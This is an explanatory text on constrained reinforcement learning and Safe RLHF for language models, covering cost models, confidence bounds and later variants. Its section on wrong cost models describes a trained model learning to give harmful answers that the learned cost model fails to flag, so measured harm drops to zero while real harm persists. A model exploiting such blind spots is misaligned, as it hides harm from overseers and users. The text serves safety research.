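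An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs causes no harm in training. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study networks that take a requested reward and a requested cost as inputs and imitate the runs that achieved them. The bound on the gap between the request and the result grows with $1/\alpha_F$, where $\alpha_F$ is the smallest share of recorded runs with the requested totals. If only one run in 1,000 combined high reward with low cost, this factor is 1,000. Asking for a low cost is therefore least reliable where safe and successful runs are rare. Bai and colleagues add a self-adjusting cost penalty and give more weight to good runs. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on a standard benchmark.

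### Fine-tuning a language model as a CMDP

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transitions are known exactly, because each token is added to the end of the text. Only the reward and the cost are unknown.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the first gap. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score highly. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that adding a cost model for harm turns this MDP into a CMDP. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the problem is

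$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and the $\beta$ term penalises moving away from it.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. Annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, so they did not have to weigh one against the other. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for instance, a full answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

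The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that a positive score means "harmful" and a negative one "safe". A score of $c$ corresponds to a harm probability of $1/(1+e^{-c})$, which is 50 per cent at 0 and about 5 per cent at −3. PPO then trains the language model with an adaptive multiplier on the cost.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both safe and harmful answers, through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to the data. Human evaluators judged the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weight did.

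The original aim was a score of at most zero for every response. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin meant to control the probability of harm. However, limiting the average does not control that probability well, because the large negative scores of very safe responses offset the positive scores of harmful ones. A model that refuses 80 per cent of prompts with a score of −5 and gives harmful answers to the rest with a score of 5 has an average of −3. For that average, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 40 per cent of responses are harmful if no score can fall below −5, and it gives no bound if scores have no lower limit. Averaging the predicted probabilities of harm instead of the scores would give 0.20, the model's actual rate of harm.

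### Later versions of Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive, and estimates the current cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores.

Other versions change what the constraint guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its cost limit. It uses the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data, tests it on another, and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. With costs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 test responses, the 95 per cent bound from Hoeffding's inequality is about 0.012 above the measured average. A candidate with a measured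 average of 0.03 would therefore pass a limit of 0.05 but fail one of 0.04.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method from the same year that constrains the whole distribution of costs through a dominance condition. The simplest such condition requires the probability of exceeding any given cost to be no higher than under a reference distribution. This also ensures that CVaR is no worse than under the reference at every risk level, but it doesn't guarantee more safety than the reference provides.

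Some successors simplify training. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost during text generation, so a designer can change the trade-off without retraining.

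### When the cost model is wrong

All these constraints limit a learned model's score, so they do not count harm that the model fails to recognise. In 2019, Ray and colleagues discussed the objection that a badly designed cost function leads to unsafe agents just as a badly designed reward does, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They replied that designers can learn costs from human data too, as Dai and colleagues later did. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over between tasks better than a reward does.

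A cost model can be accurate on held-out data and still miss many harmful responses after training, because training changes which responses the language model gives. Suppose half of the original language model's responses are harmful, and the cost model misses one in twenty of these but makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is then 97.5 per cent. Training teaches the language model to avoid harmful answers that the cost model recognises, but favours unrecognised ones that earn more reward than a refusal. In the worst case, half of all responses are still harmful after training, and the measured rate of harmful responses is zero.

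The penalty for diverging from the original model limits this effect only slightly. At a divergence of 0.1, the share of unrecognised harmful responses can rise from 2.5 to about 12 per cent, and at a divergence of 1, it can rise to about 45 per cent.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the costs of Alpaca-7B's responses to hostile prompts, but those costs came from a learned cost model, so they don't reflect any harm that model misses. The human evaluations by Dai and colleagues are better evidence, and they suggest that much of the improvement was real.

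The prompts can also change. The researchers who attacked the model between rounds found weaknesses that the original prompts had not exposed. Even a perfect cost model does not protect against this, because the constraint averages over the training prompts. If 5 per cent of those are hostile and the model answers a fifth of them harmfully, 1 per cent of all its answers are harmful. If half of the prompts in use are hostile, that figure rises to 10 per cent.

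### Allowing for the error

One response is to overestimate the cost on purpose, as CPO does with its learned safety margin. In the 2017 experiments, this margin almost completely made up for the algorithm's approximation errors, as measured by the true cost in the simulator. For language models, a designer could train several cost models and use the highest score. This helps where the models disagree, but models trained on the same labels are likely to miss the same things the annotators missed.

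Another reply is to measure the cost model's error on the trained model's own responses. Suppose people check 2,000 responses that the cost model classifies as safe and find 10 harmful ones. At 95 per cent confidence, the cost model then misses harm in at most about 0.85 per cent of such responses. If it flags 1 per cent of all responses, the actual rate of harm is at most about 1.85 per cent. This calculation needs no assumption about how the cost model works, but it assumes that the people recognise harm. They also have to repeat the check after further training or a change in the prompts.

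To handle changes in the mix of prompts, a designer can borrow from robust MDPs and apply the limit to each category of prompt separately. A model that causes harm on at most 1 per cent of prompts in every category stays within 1 per cent however the mix changes. In the example above, the model would have to cut its rate of harm on hostile prompts from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The limit still averages over the prompts within a category, so an attacker who finds one prompt that reliably causes harm can use it every time.
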